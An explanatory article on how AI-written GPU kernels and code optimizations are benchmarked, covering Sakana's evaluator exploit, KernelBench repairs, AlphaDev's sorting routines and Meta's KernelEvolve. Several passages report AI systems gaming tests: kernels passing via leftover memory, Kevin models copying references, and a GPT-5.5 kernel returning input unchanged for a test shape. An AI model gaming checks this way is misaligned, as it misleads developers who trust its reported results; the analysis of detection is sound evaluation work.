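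By 24 February, Sakana had published a statement admitting that its system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code", which let it avoid the correctness test in some cases, and that it could also exploit flaws in the benchmark's tasks. "We deeply apologize for our oversight to our readers," the company wrote, and it promised to revise the paper. In a longer extract reposted in Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer*, Sakana thanks a user called main_horse for testing the kernels.

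Sakana did not say how many kernels had escaped the test. A handful might not have changed its median speedup much, because a median does not depend on how extreme the extreme values are. If five tasks have speedups of 1.1, 1.2, 1.5, 1.8 and 150, the median is 1.5 and the mean is 31. If the last kernel is really three times slower than PyTorch, both fall to about 1.2. The claim of 10- to 100-fold gains was more vulnerable to such errors because it consisted of the extreme values.

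### How a kernel can pass without calculating anything

When a GPU program finishes with a block of memory, the numbers in it usually stay there until another program overwrites them. Suppose the evaluator runs the reference, saves a copy of the right answer, and frees the block where the reference wrote it. The new kernel then asks for space for its output and happens to receive the same block. If the kernel writes nothing, the block still holds the right answer, so the evaluator finds that it matches the saved copy and records a very short running time.

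An evaluator can prevent this by filling the output block with nonsense values before the kernel runs. It could also run the kernel before the reference, so that the kernel can't pick up the right answer from memory.

This kind of cheating can happen without anyone intending it. Language models write many broken kernels, and a few will skip some of the computation in a way that the test misses. If that happened to one candidate in a thousand, a search that tried 17,000 would produce about 17 such kernels. Each would look far faster than any correct kernel, so the search would keep it and use it as an example for the next round.

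METR had publicly described this problem on 14 February, six days before Sakana's report. It had removed a KernelBench result that was "way too fast", probably because the kernel had received the memory that held the reference's answer. Halfacree reports that Sakana had itself thrown out some early results because its system was reusing the output of an earlier PyTorch run, so the company knew about this type of failure but had not found every case.

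AlphaEvolve could not have gained speed this way in the Gemini tiling search, because it only chose tile sizes for a kernel that always did the whole multiplication.

### The average without the flawed tasks

In September 2025, the Sakana team published a follow-up, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). They ran an improved system on the 200 tasks in levels 1 and 2 and compared it with Kevin, a model that Cognition AI had trained specifically to write CUDA kernels. Sakana's system appeared to win easily, with an average speedup of 3.13, but the team found that most of the advantage came from flaws in the benchmark. Without the flawed tasks, the average speedup was 1.49.

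This was a new run with new models, so 1.49 is not a corrected version of the February figures. The run does show how much a minority of tasks can raise an average. The paper lists nearly 90 of the 200 tasks as flawed. If both figures are ordinary means over all the tasks they cover, the flawed tasks averaged a speedup of about 5.2.

The size of the drop depends on what counts as a flaw. METR had removed 45 of the 250 tasks (the Sakana team rounds this to about 40), mostly because their outputs were too small, too uniform or too insensitive to the input. Lange and colleagues used similar rules but also asked a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to identify tasks whose PyTorch reference was inefficient. It flagged more than 70 of the tasks on their list. With a less strict judge, they would have kept more of these tasks and probably reported an average above 1.49.

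### Why a correct kernel can still have an inflated score

Leftover memory makes an incorrect kernel appear correct, but a kernel can exploit most of the other flaws on these lists and still pass a sound correctness test.

The most common problem is an inefficient reference program. In one KernelBench task, the PyTorch reference writes out a diagonal matrix in full, including the zeros that make up almost all of it, and multiplies it by another matrix the standard way. With 4,096 rows and columns, that takes about 137 billion operations. Multiplying each row of the other matrix by the corresponding diagonal entry gives the same answer with 17 million. In the September run, Sakana's system found this shortcut, and its kernel ran 51 times as fast as the reference. The output was correct, but a programmer could have got most of the speedup by rewriting one line of PyTorch. The 57-fold speedup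 that Sakana advertised in February was for the same operation and probably has the same explanation.

PyTorch also has its own compiler, which merges operations automatically and is a tougher baseline for large programs. In the February report, the median kernel for the complete networks in level 3 ran at 0.92 times the speed of the compiled program, so for half of the networks an engineer would have done better by turning on the compiler.

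Some tasks have the same answer for every input. Softmax turns a list of scores into shares that add up to 1, so if the list has only one score, its share is always 1. One level 2 task performs a long three-dimensional calculation, reduces it to a single number at each position, and applies softmax to that number. Sakana's system wrote a kernel that outputs a constant instead, and the kernel ran 124 times as fast as PyTorch. It is correct for the task as written, but it would be useless in a network where the calculation affected the output.

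KernelBench also gives each task a single input shape. Lange and colleagues tested some of their own kernels on shapes that the search had not used. Kernels for two simple operations lost much of their advantage, while a kernel for a block of ResNet kept it. A kernel that is fast on only a few shapes can still be useful in a training run that uses only those shapes.

Timing can mislead when a task is too small. The computer has to launch a kernel before the GPU can start calculating, which takes a few microseconds regardless of how much work follows. If PyTorch runs a chain of three kernels, each needing 5 microseconds to launch and 1 to calculate, the total is 18 microseconds. A merged kernel that launches once and does the same calculations takes 8, a speedup of 2.25. With a thousand times more data, the two versions would take about 3,015 and 3,005 microseconds, so the speedup would almost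 vanish. Launch time can also hide a real improvement. If it makes up most of both running times, making the calculation three times faster barely changes the total.

### Repairing the tests

The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab fixed many of these problems in a new version of the benchmark, *KernelBench v0.1*. It enlarges the small tasks and shrinks the slowest so that each one in levels 1 and 2 takes between 1 and 15 milliseconds on an Nvidia H100. One simple task grew from 0.013 milliseconds to almost 7, so a 5-microsecond kernel launch would fall from 38% of its running time to less than 0.1%.

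The lab repaired most of the tasks that METR had removed and replaced only those it considered beyond repair. It kept some unusual operations because real networks use them. The new version can also draw test inputs from several kinds of random distribution, but only if the user asks.

KernelBench v0.1 also explains how to spot impossible results by comparing a kernel's running time with the limits of the hardware. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices of 16-bit numbers takes about 137 billion operations, and an H100 can perform at most 990 trillion a second, so a kernel that does all of them needs at least 0.138 milliseconds. If PyTorch takes 0.2 milliseconds, the largest possible speedup is about 1.45, and a reported speedup of 10 must be wrong. This check can be done without access to the code, but it can't detect a fake speedup of 1.3.

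Sakana responded with a new benchmark, robust-kbench, published with the September paper. It has fewer tasks than KernelBench but tests each kernel with several input shapes and starting values. Unlike KernelBench, it also includes the backward pass, the part of training that works out how to change each weight. Sakana's system made some forward operations up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch, but its gains on the backward pass were smaller.

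The team also used language models to check each kernel for errors before running it. The models were right 73% to 82% of the time, depending on the type of error, on test sets where guessing would be right about half the time. That is accurate enough to save time by discarding bad candidates early, but not to replace a test on the GPU.

Loopholes do more harm when a model is trained on kernel tasks, because the model learns to repeat whatever earns a reward. In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) describe models that copied the PyTorch reference instead of writing a kernel. The researchers added strict rules that gave such answers no credit. Under these rules, the best of Kevin's 16 separate attempts at each task averaged 1.10 times the speed of PyTorch across 100 test tasks. Single attempts averaged only 0.40 times the speed of PyTorch, partly because failures counted as zero.

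### What the public benchmark made possible

The Sakana episode also supports using benchmarks as evidence. Because the kernel's code, the task and the evaluator were all public, outsiders found within a day that the claimed 150-fold speedup did not hold. Nobody outside Google could check the Gemini kernel's speedup this way.

Public tasks also let researchers separate a model's ability from the method around it, which a company's report on one deployed kernel can't do. METR gave the older language models a better search procedure, with up to 300 attempts per task and feedback from the GPU. On its filtered version of KernelBench, which includes 14 harder tasks of its own, the average speedup was 1.81. The original results, with much less effort per task, had reached 1.05. METR also calculated that optimizing a PyTorch program this way would pay for itself once the program had run for about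 27 hours on an H100.

Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, reported the exploit in his newsletter *Import AI 401* on 24 February but still called some of Sakana's results impressive. He expected at least one widely used CUDA kernel to come from AI-driven optimization by the end of 2025.

The quick correction depended on luck, though. A 150-fold speedup was implausible enough to prompt a test, and main_horse ran one. A false 1.3-fold speedup among 17,000 kernels could have gone unnoticed for much longer. Production use would soon expose a kernel that calculated nothing, even if nobody published its code, because the kernel would ruin the system's output.

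### Whether scores hold up in late 2026

Speedups on the standard KernelBench test still shrink under stricter testing. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a July study from Meta and Stanford, provides the best evidence. It tested seven models on all three KernelBench levels. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest average speedup under the usual rules, at 1.43. With a better baseline and more varied inputs, its average fell to 0.88, meaning its kernels took about 14% longer than PyTorch. No other model averaged above 1 under the stricter test either.

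Most of the drop came from changing the baseline. Recent Nvidia GPUs have units for matrix multiplication that run much faster with slightly less precise arithmetic. One line of code turns them on in PyTorch, but the standard KernelBench reference leaves them off. A model could therefore get a large speedup just by using these units, as most engineers already do. Turning them on made PyTorch more than 1.5 times as fast on 24% of the tasks. On level 2, that change alone cut GPT-5.5's average speedup from 1.67 to 0.88.

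Zhang and colleagues found a different problem when they reran each kernel on inputs that were three times as large, a hundredth as large, and negative. KernelBench's standard inputs in this study were random numbers between 0 and 1. One task asks for ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that checked for the shape of the test input and returned the input unchanged. The output was correct because the test had no negative numbers, and the kernel scored a speedup of 374. Rejecting the kernels that failed on the new inputs lowered GPT-5.5's average on level 1 from 1.37 to 1.17, even before the change of baseline.

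GPT-5.5's kernels can be useful even with an average speedup below 1, because an engineer can use the faster ones and keep PyTorch for the rest. They beat the faster PyTorch baseline on 52% of the level 1 tasks, 65% of level 2 and 32% of level 3. METR's 2025 figures assume the engineer makes this choice and count every failure or slowdown as a speedup of 1. Zhang and colleagues leave out wrong kernels but count slow ones at their measured speedup, and Baronio and colleagues count wrong kernels as zero.

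These rules can give the same kernels different scores. Suppose a model attempts four tasks, doubles the speed on two, halves it on one, and gets one wrong. METR's rule gives an average of 1.41, Zhang and colleagues' gives 1.26, and Baronio and colleagues' gives 1.13. Much of the gap between METR's 1.81 and GPT-5.5's 0.88 may come from the choice of rule and from the faster baseline, so the gap is not evidence that models got worse between 2025 and 2026.

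Zhang and colleagues also found that 28% of GPT-5.5's correct kernels had higher peak memory use than PyTorch. Such a kernel could beat PyTorch on the benchmark and still be unusable in a large model that already fills the GPU's memory.

AI can probably do better now than their results show. Each model had five tries at a task but could not run its code and improve it, whereas engineers using AI would normally let it do both. The team tested the models in May 2026, and stronger ones have come out since.

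Benchmarks based on production systems are stricter still. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) takes its tasks from records of real model serving and, following Amdahl's law, weights each operation and shape by its share of the running time. It also hides where each task came from so that agents can't recall a known solution. The benchmark compares each kernel with the fastest time the hardware would allow. The best of six coding agents scored 10.7% of that limit, and none matched the kernel already in production.

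*FastKernels* (2026) reports that kernels with good benchmark scores routinely do worse inside real software for serving language models, where the interfaces, compilers and workloads differ from those in the tests. Similarly, AlphaEvolve's first attempt at Google's encryption code sped up polynomial multiplication but not the full calculation.

Newer benchmarks also check for cheating directly. After a normal run, *KernelGenBench* (2026) replaces the AI-written kernel with one that does nothing and runs the program again. If the output is the same, the AI-written kernel wasn't producing it. This should catch programs that reuse results left in memory and programs that call a standard library instead. Turing's *Introducing KernelQuest* (2026) presents 100 engineer-written tasks that require a genuine kernel in Triton, another language for GPU code, as well as a fast time. In a funding proposal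 on Manifund, the developer of an independent kernel benchmark describes publishing the full record of each run and checking it for reward hacking before listing the score. Several impressive results failed that check.

Models are still improving quickly, even if their kernels fall short of these stricter standards. In METR's November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that METR gave people and models the same tasks and rated each task's difficulty by how long the people took. By this measure, some abilities are still growing exponentially, though models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding.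 Models can improve fast on such tasks and still score low on the production benchmark, where agents have to compete with kernels already in use and with the limits of the hardware.

In another METR experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants spent eight hours speeding up a script that fine-tunes a model, or trains it further on new data. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 did in eight. This was a pilot, and it compared two AI models rather than people with and without AI. Its advantage is that it timed the whole script, so a faster kernel helped a participant only if the script finished sooner.

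Models seem to be weaker at designing tests than at passing them. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Designing a whole evaluation is harder than adding negative numbers to a ReLU test, and AI may already help find loopholes in existing evaluators. But a developer who lets the same model write the kernel and the test would have little protection against a mistake that affects both.

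## AlphaDev's sorting code: a deployed gain that anyone can test

AlphaDev, a DeepMind system that learns by trial and error to write very short programs, produced code for sorting three, four or five numbers. The open-source project LLVM added this code to its widely used version of the C++ standard library in April 2022, and DeepMind announced the result in June 2023. The code is both public and in use, whereas Sakana's kernels were not in use and the Gemini kernel is not public.

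### A game of adding instructions

Programs typically sort a long list by splitting it into shorter and shorter pieces, then calling a small routine on each piece of a few numbers. Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, had AlphaDev write these small routines in assembly, the basic instructions a processor carries out. They set the task up as a single-player game in which AlphaDev adds one instruction per turn, such as copying a number or comparing two of them. AlphaDev scores well if the program sorts the test sequences correctly and is short or fast. A neural network trained on earlier games guides the search for good moves. The method comes from AlphaZero, DeepMind's system for chess and Go, and doesn't use a language model trained on human code.

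AlphaDev's sorting code is easier to check for correctness than a GPU kernel. A routine that only compares and copies numbers treats 1, 2, 3 the same as 10, 200, 3,000, because only their order matters. Counting ties, three numbers can arrive in 13 orders and five can arrive in 541. A program that sorts all of them correctly is correct for every input of that length. Seven numbers have 47,293 orders, but Mankowitz and colleagues proved that for routines of this kind it is enough to test all 128 sequences of seven zeros and ones.

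AlphaDev's routine for sorting three numbers has 17 instructions, one fewer than the human version the team used as a baseline. Its routine for five numbers has 42 instead of 46, and its routine for four has 28, the same as the human version.

AlphaDev saves one instruction when sorting three numbers by using a shortcut that the team calls the swap move. The usual method first puts the second and third numbers, B and C, in order, and later finds the smallest of A, B and C. Since B is then no larger than C, the smaller of A and B is the smallest of all three, so the program can leave C out of that step. Mankowitz and Michi (2023), in *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms*, compare the swap move to a famous surprise move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program.

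### From 71% to 1%

The team translated the routines into C++ and timed them with LLVM's benchmark. The table shows the change in running time on randomly ordered numbers, from Mankowitz and colleagues' full results.

| Numbers to sort | Whole numbers, Intel Skylake | Whole numbers, ARMv8 | Whole numbers, AMD Zen 2 | Decimals, Intel Skylake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −55.2% | −51.0% | −60.2% | −60.7% |
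| 5 | −70.9% | −61.0% | −69.7% | −71.1% |
| 16 | −9.1% | −4.6% | −2.7% | +2.1% |
| 1,024 | −2.8% | −2.6% | −0.7% | +0.5% |
| 262,144 | −1.0% | −1.7% | no clear change | +1.2% |

In the announcement, Mankowitz and Michi describe the library as up to 70% faster on short sequences and about 1.7% faster on those above 250,000 numbers. The published timings suggest that the 70% is a reduction in time. On the Intel chip, sorting five whole numbers went from 6.79 nanoseconds per number to 1.98, which is 71% less time, or 3.4 times the speed. Google's "23% speedup" could mean either 23% less time or 1.23 times the speed.

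The 1.7% figure is somewhat high. The team tested three types of number on three processors, and the average saving on the longest sequences was about 1%. The largest saving was 2.8%, and sorting decimals on the Intel chip got slower.

The gain shrinks because a long sort spends most of its time splitting the list, which the new routines don't speed up. If the new routines take 71% less time than the old ones and shorten the whole sort by 1%, then by Amdahl's law the old ones took up about 1.4% of the sort's running time. This figure is rough because a long sort doesn't call the three routines in the same proportions as the short tests do.

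Mankowitz and colleagues estimate that computers call these routines trillions of times a day. On the Intel chip, the new code saves about 24 nanoseconds per five-number sort, so a trillion sorts save 24,000 seconds, or less than seven hours on one processor core. Ten trillion a day would free about three cores. By comparison, a 1% saving on a 10,000-chip training run frees about 100 chips. The sorting code runs in far more places than the Gemini kernel, but it probably saves much less computing.

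### How much of the gain came from AlphaDev

The old library code had many branches, points where a comparison determines what the program does next. A processor predicts which way each branch will go and starts work early. When the prediction is wrong, as it often is on random data, the processor discards that work. The new routines have no branches. They run the same instructions every time and use conditional copies to put each number in place.

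Programmers knew this technique well before AlphaDev. Codish, Cruz-Filipe and colleagues (2015), in *Applying Sorting Networks to Synthesize Optimized Sorting Libraries*, reported significant speedups from branch-free routines for the short pieces in quicksort, a standard sorting method. Bingmann, Marianczuk and Sanders (2020), in *Engineering Faster Sorters for Small Sets of Items*, also studied fast branch-free code for small sets. Yet Mankowitz and colleagues say AlphaDev's change was the first to this part of LLVM's library in over a decade. They present this as a sign that the code was hard to improve, but it could equally mean that nobody had tried very hard.

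The four-number routine shows how much the old baseline mattered. In LLVM's source code, it consists of five ordinary compare-and-swap steps, without AlphaDev's shortcut, and AlphaDev had found nothing shorter than the human version. It still takes 64% less time than the old code when sorting whole numbers on the Intel chip. A programmer could have achieved that gain years earlier by copying a known method into the library.

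AlphaDev's advantage over good branch-free code is much smaller. For routines that accept any length up to three, four or five, the team's human-written baseline already used branch-free parts. AlphaDev's versions were 1.04 to 1.06 times as fast.

A simpler search that makes random edits could also find some of the same routines. When Mankowitz and colleagues started it from a good human program, it matched AlphaDev on sorting three, four and five numbers, using less computation. It failed when it started from nothing, and AlphaDev beat it on the variable-length routines from either starting point.

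### Eleven weeks of public review

DeepMind's Marco Gelmi submitted the code to LLVM on 24 January 2022, more than a year before the *Nature* paper. In *Introduce branchless sorting functions for sort3, sort4 and sort5*, Gelmi (2022) told reviewers that reinforcement learning had generated the routines and gave them benchmark results for three types of processor. The public discussion that followed narrowed the change considerably.

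Reviewers noticed early on that some of the four-number results were poor. Those tests sorted the same arrangement over and over, so the processor could predict the old code's branches, which then took almost no time. On random arrangements, the new code did very well. Nikolas Klauser, a reviewer, accepted this explanation but asked whether the change could cover more types of data. Gelmi tried it on whole numbers that may be missing, but on ARM the new code took up to 14% longer, so the team left that type out.

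Another problem was that the new code makes more comparisons on average than the old. This is worthwhile when comparing two numbers takes a single instruction, but a program may sort by its own rule, such as looking up each item's price in a table. If the rule is slow, the extra comparisons can take more time than the branches did. Louis Dionne, who had the final say on the change, suggested using the new routines only with simple comparisons, and Gelmi agreed.

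The review also exposed gaps in LLVM's tests. Arthur O'Dwyer asked why an existing test had failed to catch needless copying in the new code, and Dionne asked for tests on more kinds of data. While adding them, Gelmi noted that the current tests checked only whether the output was in order, not whether it contained the original numbers, and added the missing check. A routine that filled the list with zeros would have passed the old tests, much like the GPU kernels that scored well without doing the required computation.

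At one point O'Dwyer proposed leaving the change in "suspended animation" for a while, partly because the library's sorting code was due for other work. Dionne approved the change on 6 April, calling it "a no-brainer" now that it applied only where it was known to help. Klauser merged it two days later.

### Shorter and faster routines

The *Nature* paper states that no program shorter than 17 instructions can sort three numbers, and that a search through roughly 10³² programs proved it. A month later, *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (Neri, 2023) presented two shorter programs that do so, with 14 and 15 instructions.

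The 14-instruction version is shorter because it contains a loop, but it isn't always quicker. Given 3, 2, 1, it runs the loop twice and executes 20 instructions. The 15-instruction version has no loops or branches and looks up where each number belongs in a small table. DeepMind's proof may still hold under AlphaDev's rules, which used only part of the processor's instruction set and let a program read and write each memory location only once. The paper states the claim without those restrictions, and as stated it is false.

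Neri also found that a plain C++ routine was 1.06 to 1.29 times as fast as AlphaDev's 17-instruction program, depending on the compiler and processor. The routine uses the classic three compare-and-swap steps, and Neri doesn't claim to have invented it. It was faster even though recent compilers turn it into 18 instructions, one more than AlphaDev's program and the same number as DeepMind's human baseline.

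Neri timed AlphaDev's published assembly, not the C++ translation in LLVM's library. Compilers can rearrange C++ to suit the processor but have to leave the assembly as it is, so the library's version may be faster. Neri published the code and links to live benchmarks, so anyone can rerun them.

Others have built on DeepMind's released routines. *Improving Merge Sort and Quick Sort Performance by Utilizing Alphadev's Sorting Networks* (2025) tests 11 ways of using them inside merge sort and quicksort. In merge sort, the routines for six, seven and eight numbers gave consistent speedups on lists of 10,000 to a million items. Most of the variable-length routines made no significant difference, even though AlphaDev had beaten the random search most clearly on those. The baseline was a textbook version of each method, so the gains over a well-tuned library would probably be smaller.

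The largest improvement to LLVM's sorting of long lists came from a programmer who proposed a better way of splitting the list in March 2022, while reviewers were still discussing AlphaDev's code. nilayvaish (2022) reported in *Modify std::sort* that the new method took 52% less time on 262,144 random whole numbers, in the same benchmark where AlphaDev's routines saved about 1%. However, lists that were already in order took 45% longer. LLVM's users can see both results and judge which applies to their own lists.

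### Still in the library

AlphaDev's routines were still in LLVM's source code in May 2026. The swap move appears once in the routine for three numbers and three times in the routine for five. The library uses these routines only for ordinary numbers stored side by side in memory and sorted in increasing or decreasing order, much as the reviewers had decided.

The code around AlphaDev's routines has had more problems. According to LLVM's change log, developers simplified the sorting code in August 2024, undid the change in September because of a slowdown, and restored it in October. The change had made sorting slower on small inputs but fixed an earlier slowdown on large ones, and they decided the trade was worth it. They had also withdrawn another sorting optimization from a 2023 release, after programs with faulty comparison rules began reading memory outside their lists. Nothing in the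 log suggests that AlphaDev's routines caused either problem.

### What the Gemini kernel's figures leave open

Outsiders could test AlphaDev's baseline, the size of its gain and how the gain varies with the data because they had the old code, the new code and the benchmark. Google has released none of these for the Gemini kernel. If Google's old tiling heuristic was as dated as LLVM's sorting code, much of the 23% speedup could have come from catching up with known methods.

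This doesn't make the Gemini result worse than AlphaDev's. Neri's note and the LLVM review make AlphaDev look less impressive than its announcement did, but most results would probably look less impressive under the same scrutiny. Google's Gemini figures could shrink in similar ways if outsiders were able to test them.

Because AlphaDev's code is public, anyone can time its five-number sort, but nobody knows how many such sorts the world's computers run, on what data, or how much time the faster code saves in total. DeepMind's "trillions" is an estimate. Google runs all of Gemini's training itself, so it is in a much better position to know how much time its kernel saves.

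## Meta's KernelEvolve and other company reports of deployed speedups

Google published two figures for the Gemini kernel, one for its average speedup and one for training time. Meta has published much more about the AI-written kernels in its advertising system, including running times for particular input shapes and gains for whole models. These kernels come from KernelEvolve, a system in which language models write and improve code for Nvidia and AMD GPUs and for MTIA, the AI chips Meta designs for its own data centres.

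*KernelEvolve* (Meta's KernelEvolve team, 2026) reports that Meta chooses ads with more than 1,500 models. Besides matrix multiplications, these models run over 200 preprocessing operations, which turn raw data such as a page's ID number into inputs a model can use. Chip makers' libraries cover few of these operations. An expert needs two to eight weeks to write a good kernel for one operation on one kind of chip. At four weeks each, writing kernels for 200 operations on three kinds of chip would take one expert 46 years. A new generation of chips arrives every 12 to 18 months.

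### Tree search with a library of manuals

An engineer tells KernelEvolve which operation to speed up and on which chip. A language model writes several kernels independently, usually in Triton, a language that compiles for all three kinds of chip. The system then builds a tree by revising kernels, with each branch linking a kernel to a revised version. A kernel's score is the running time of compiled PyTorch code divided by the kernel's running time, or zero if the kernel crashes or gives a wrong answer.

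KernelEvolve can revise only the best kernel so far, or it can spend some attempts on weaker ones in case they lead to something better. According to Meta's engineering post *KernelEvolve* (2026), the model's prompt for a revision may include the parent kernel's history, the results of other revisions of the same parent, both, or neither. Omitting both gives the search a way out of a dead end.

So far this resembles AlphaEvolve, but KernelEvolve does more to diagnose slow code. Profilers record whether a kernel is waiting for memory, short of arithmetic capacity or leaving parts of the chip idle. The system uses the result to search a library of hardware manuals and tuning advice. If memory is the problem, for example, the next prompt includes documentation on the chip's memory. These lookups matter most for MTIA, because Meta keeps the chip's documentation private and public language models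 were not trained on code for it. KernelEvolve also adds techniques that worked to the library for later searches.

Like KernelBench, KernelEvolve checks each kernel's output against PyTorch's. Meta describes the standard as "bitwise accuracy", which would mean that every digit matches, but the KernelEvolve team describes a looser test that allows small differences. The second description is more believable, since reordering additions often changes the last digits.

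### Perfect scores on the benchmarks

KernelEvolve produced a correct kernel for all 250 KernelBench problems. Sakana's system had matched or beaten PyTorch on 186 of them in February 2025. The KernelEvolve paper reports only correctness for these problems. The engineering post says every kernel was also faster than its PyTorch reference, but it doesn't give the speedups, so a kernel that was only 1% faster would count. Many KernelBench references are also easy to beat.

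The team also used KernelEvolve to write kernels for 160 basic PyTorch operations, such as addition and cosine, on an Nvidia H100, an AMD MI350 and a third-generation MTIA. All 480 kernels were correct, but their speed varied. Of six examples that the paper follows through the search, the cosine kernel reached about three times PyTorch's speed, while one for addition never exceeded 0.7 times.

The team presents this test as a check of coverage more than speed, and a slow but correct addition kernel is useful on a chip that has none. But a perfect score after a long search is weak evidence of how reliable the model is on a single attempt, because KernelEvolve can discard hundreds of failures and keep the one kernel that passes.

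### A convolution that saves time by not moving data

The team report speedups of 1.25 to 17 times on Meta's own workloads. One of the best-documented cases is a model that reads a user's history as a sequence of events. It uses one-dimensional convolution, which slides a small window along the sequence to summarise short stretches of it. In production, a batch contains 2,048 sequences of length 200, with 96 numbers at each position before and after the convolution.

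With 16-bit numbers on an H100, PyTorch's standard routine takes 0.342 milliseconds and KernelEvolve's kernel takes 0.149, a speedup of 2.30x. Engineers already knew that presenting the sequence as a two-dimensional image, so that Nvidia's best convolution code can handle it, is faster than the standard routine. That method takes 0.241 milliseconds, so KernelEvolve's speedup over it is 1.62x. With 32-bit numbers, which Meta uses to train the model, that speedup is 1.30x.

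A breakdown of the running times shows that the gain came from rearranging the data less. In the standard version, Nvidia's convolution took only 26% of the time, while 56% went on rearranging the data into the order Nvidia's code expects and then back again. KernelEvolve's kernel skipped nearly all of this rearranging by working on the data in its original order, although its convolution took about twice as long as Nvidia's.

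By these timings, the old code would be about 20% faster than the new kernel if the rest of the model already kept its data in Nvidia's preferred order. The timings are approximate because profiling slows the code down, and changing the order throughout the model might be impractical. Still, a programmer could have looked for the same saving in either the kernel or the order of the model's data, while KernelEvolve searched only for a faster kernel.

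The search took 300 steps. The paper plots each kernel's score as one divided by its running time. If that time is in seconds, the early drafts took about 0.5 milliseconds. Those drafts were slower than PyTorch, so most of the improvement came from later revisions.

The finished kernel works well only for input shapes like the ones Meta uses. On 64 sequences of length 1,024 with 768 numbers at each position, it takes twice as long as the two-dimensional method. Meta's software therefore checks the input shape and uses PyTorch's code when that is faster.

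All these figures are for one operation, and the team don't report how much faster the whole model became. An appendix includes the new kernel, both baselines and the timing scripts, so anyone with an H100 can repeat the comparison.

Two entries in the paper's list of speedups, 6.5 for one-dimensional convolution and 4.7 for two-dimensional convolution, appear to be one kernel measured against two baselines. They match that kernel's speedups on MTIA over the standard routine and over the two-dimensional method. On AMD's MI350, its speedup over the two-dimensional method is only 1.06.

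### A 9.8-fold speedup when there is nothing to cut

KernelEvolve also rewrote an operation that shortens each user's history to a maximum number of events. Each event has several features, such as the format of an ad and the page it appeared on. The old PyTorch code looped over the features one at a time. KernelEvolve's version handles them together, which nobody had implemented before because keeping track of lists of different lengths is awkward.

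The paper lists a 9.8x speedup for this kernel. That figure comes from a test with nine features, 200 events and a limit of 200, so no events had to be cut. The old code took 1.44 milliseconds to check the features one at a time, while the new kernel checked them all at once in 0.15 milliseconds. With five features and a limit of 100, half the events had to be cut, and the speedup was only 1.4x.

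The new kernel took more than twice as long as the old code with a single feature and a limit of 100. The paper lists the speedup in that case as 1.0, presumably because the service would switch back to PyTorch.

In what the team call "production end-to-end benchmarks", the kernel is twice as fast as the old code. That speedup is almost certainly for the operation alone, not the whole service. According to the paper, a typical request for a different model takes about 40 milliseconds. If requests here take about as long, removing a step of one or two milliseconds could not double their speed.

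### When a missing kernel costs more than a slow one

Another preprocessing step replaces ID numbers with positions in a table. The older MTIA v2i chip lacks five of the basic operations PyTorch needs for this step, so PyTorch has to send that part of the work to a CPU and wait for the result. KernelEvolve's kernel does the whole step on the chip. With a 10,000-entry table, it ran at 0.78 times PyTorch's speed on batches of 2,000 and about four times PyTorch's speed on batches of 50,000.

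The alternative is to do the preprocessing on a separate group of servers, and the team measured the latency of this setup for one production model. The median request took 58 milliseconds. The servers with MTIA chips took about 42 of these and the preprocessing took 4, which leaves about 12 for sending data between machines. Even if a kernel on the chip took 4 milliseconds when a well-tuned one would take 0.4, it would still be faster than sending the data to another server.

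Using separate servers for preprocessing delays the slowest requests more. With separate servers, 1% of requests took longer than 97 milliseconds, close to Meta's limit of 100. That figure was 61 milliseconds when the program making the request did the preprocessing itself. Neither arrangement used a KernelEvolve kernel, so the comparison shows how much delay a missing kernel can add, but doesn't measure how much time Meta saved by writing one.

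A speedup can't measure this kind of benefit well, because there is no old kernel to time. According to the team, one missing operation can keep a whole model off a new chip, even if that operation needs very little computing.

### Seventeen-fold and 1%

The largest speedup in the paper, 17-fold, is for part of a training calculation on MTIA that rescales numbers to a standard size. This speedup applies to one operation, so it isn't directly comparable to the 1% cut in the time of a whole Gemini training run. By Amdahl's law, a 17-fold speedup of an operation that takes 1.06% of a run saves about 1%, as does a 1.23-fold speedup of one that takes 5.3%. The team don't report how much of a run the rescaling takes, and it isn't among their detailed case studies.

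The baselines also differ. Google compared its heuristic with one that experts had written for the same kernel, while Meta compared its kernel with PyTorch on a chip for which few people have written code. A large speedup on such a chip may mainly reflect how little work had gone into the old code.

Two figures in Meta's engineering post are more comparable to Google's 1%. KernelEvolve raised the training throughput of one ads model on MTIA by over 25%, and the inference throughput of Andromeda, another ads model, by over 60% on Nvidia GPUs. Throughput is the amount of work done per second, so a 25% rise means the same training takes 20% less time, and a 60% rise means five GPUs can do work that used to take eight.

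The baseline for Andromeda was reasonably strong, since the model already used PyTorch's compiler and chip makers' libraries. If the rise came from kernels alone, the kernels KernelEvolve replaced must have taken up much of the original running time: 75% of it, if they became twice as fast on average. KernelEvolve must therefore have rewritten much of the model, whereas AlphaEvolve changed the tile sizes in one of Gemini's kernels.

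Meta made these measurements itself. The post doesn't list the kernels behind either figure, the number of chips or the length of the test. It also doesn't specify whether the 60% came from live traffic or a trial on recorded requests. Readers can rerun the convolution, which is a small part of one model, but they can't check the gains that affect Meta's costs.

### Thousands of small edits at Google

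Google's ECO speeds up many ordinary programs rather than a few heavily used kernels. Lin, Maas and colleagues (2025) collected about 55,000 past changes that had made Google's C++ code faster. Many of these changes fix simple waste, such as copying a large table just to read one entry, or adding items to a list without reserving space, which forces the computer to move the list each time it outgrows its memory.

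ECO searches Google's code for similar waste in functions that use a lot of computing, and a version of Gemini rewrites the wasteful code. Automatic tests and a self-review by the model filter out bad edits, then the programmers responsible for the code accept or reject the rest. Google had accepted more than 6,400 of these changes, covering over 25,000 lines, and had withdrawn fewer than 0.5% because of problems in production.

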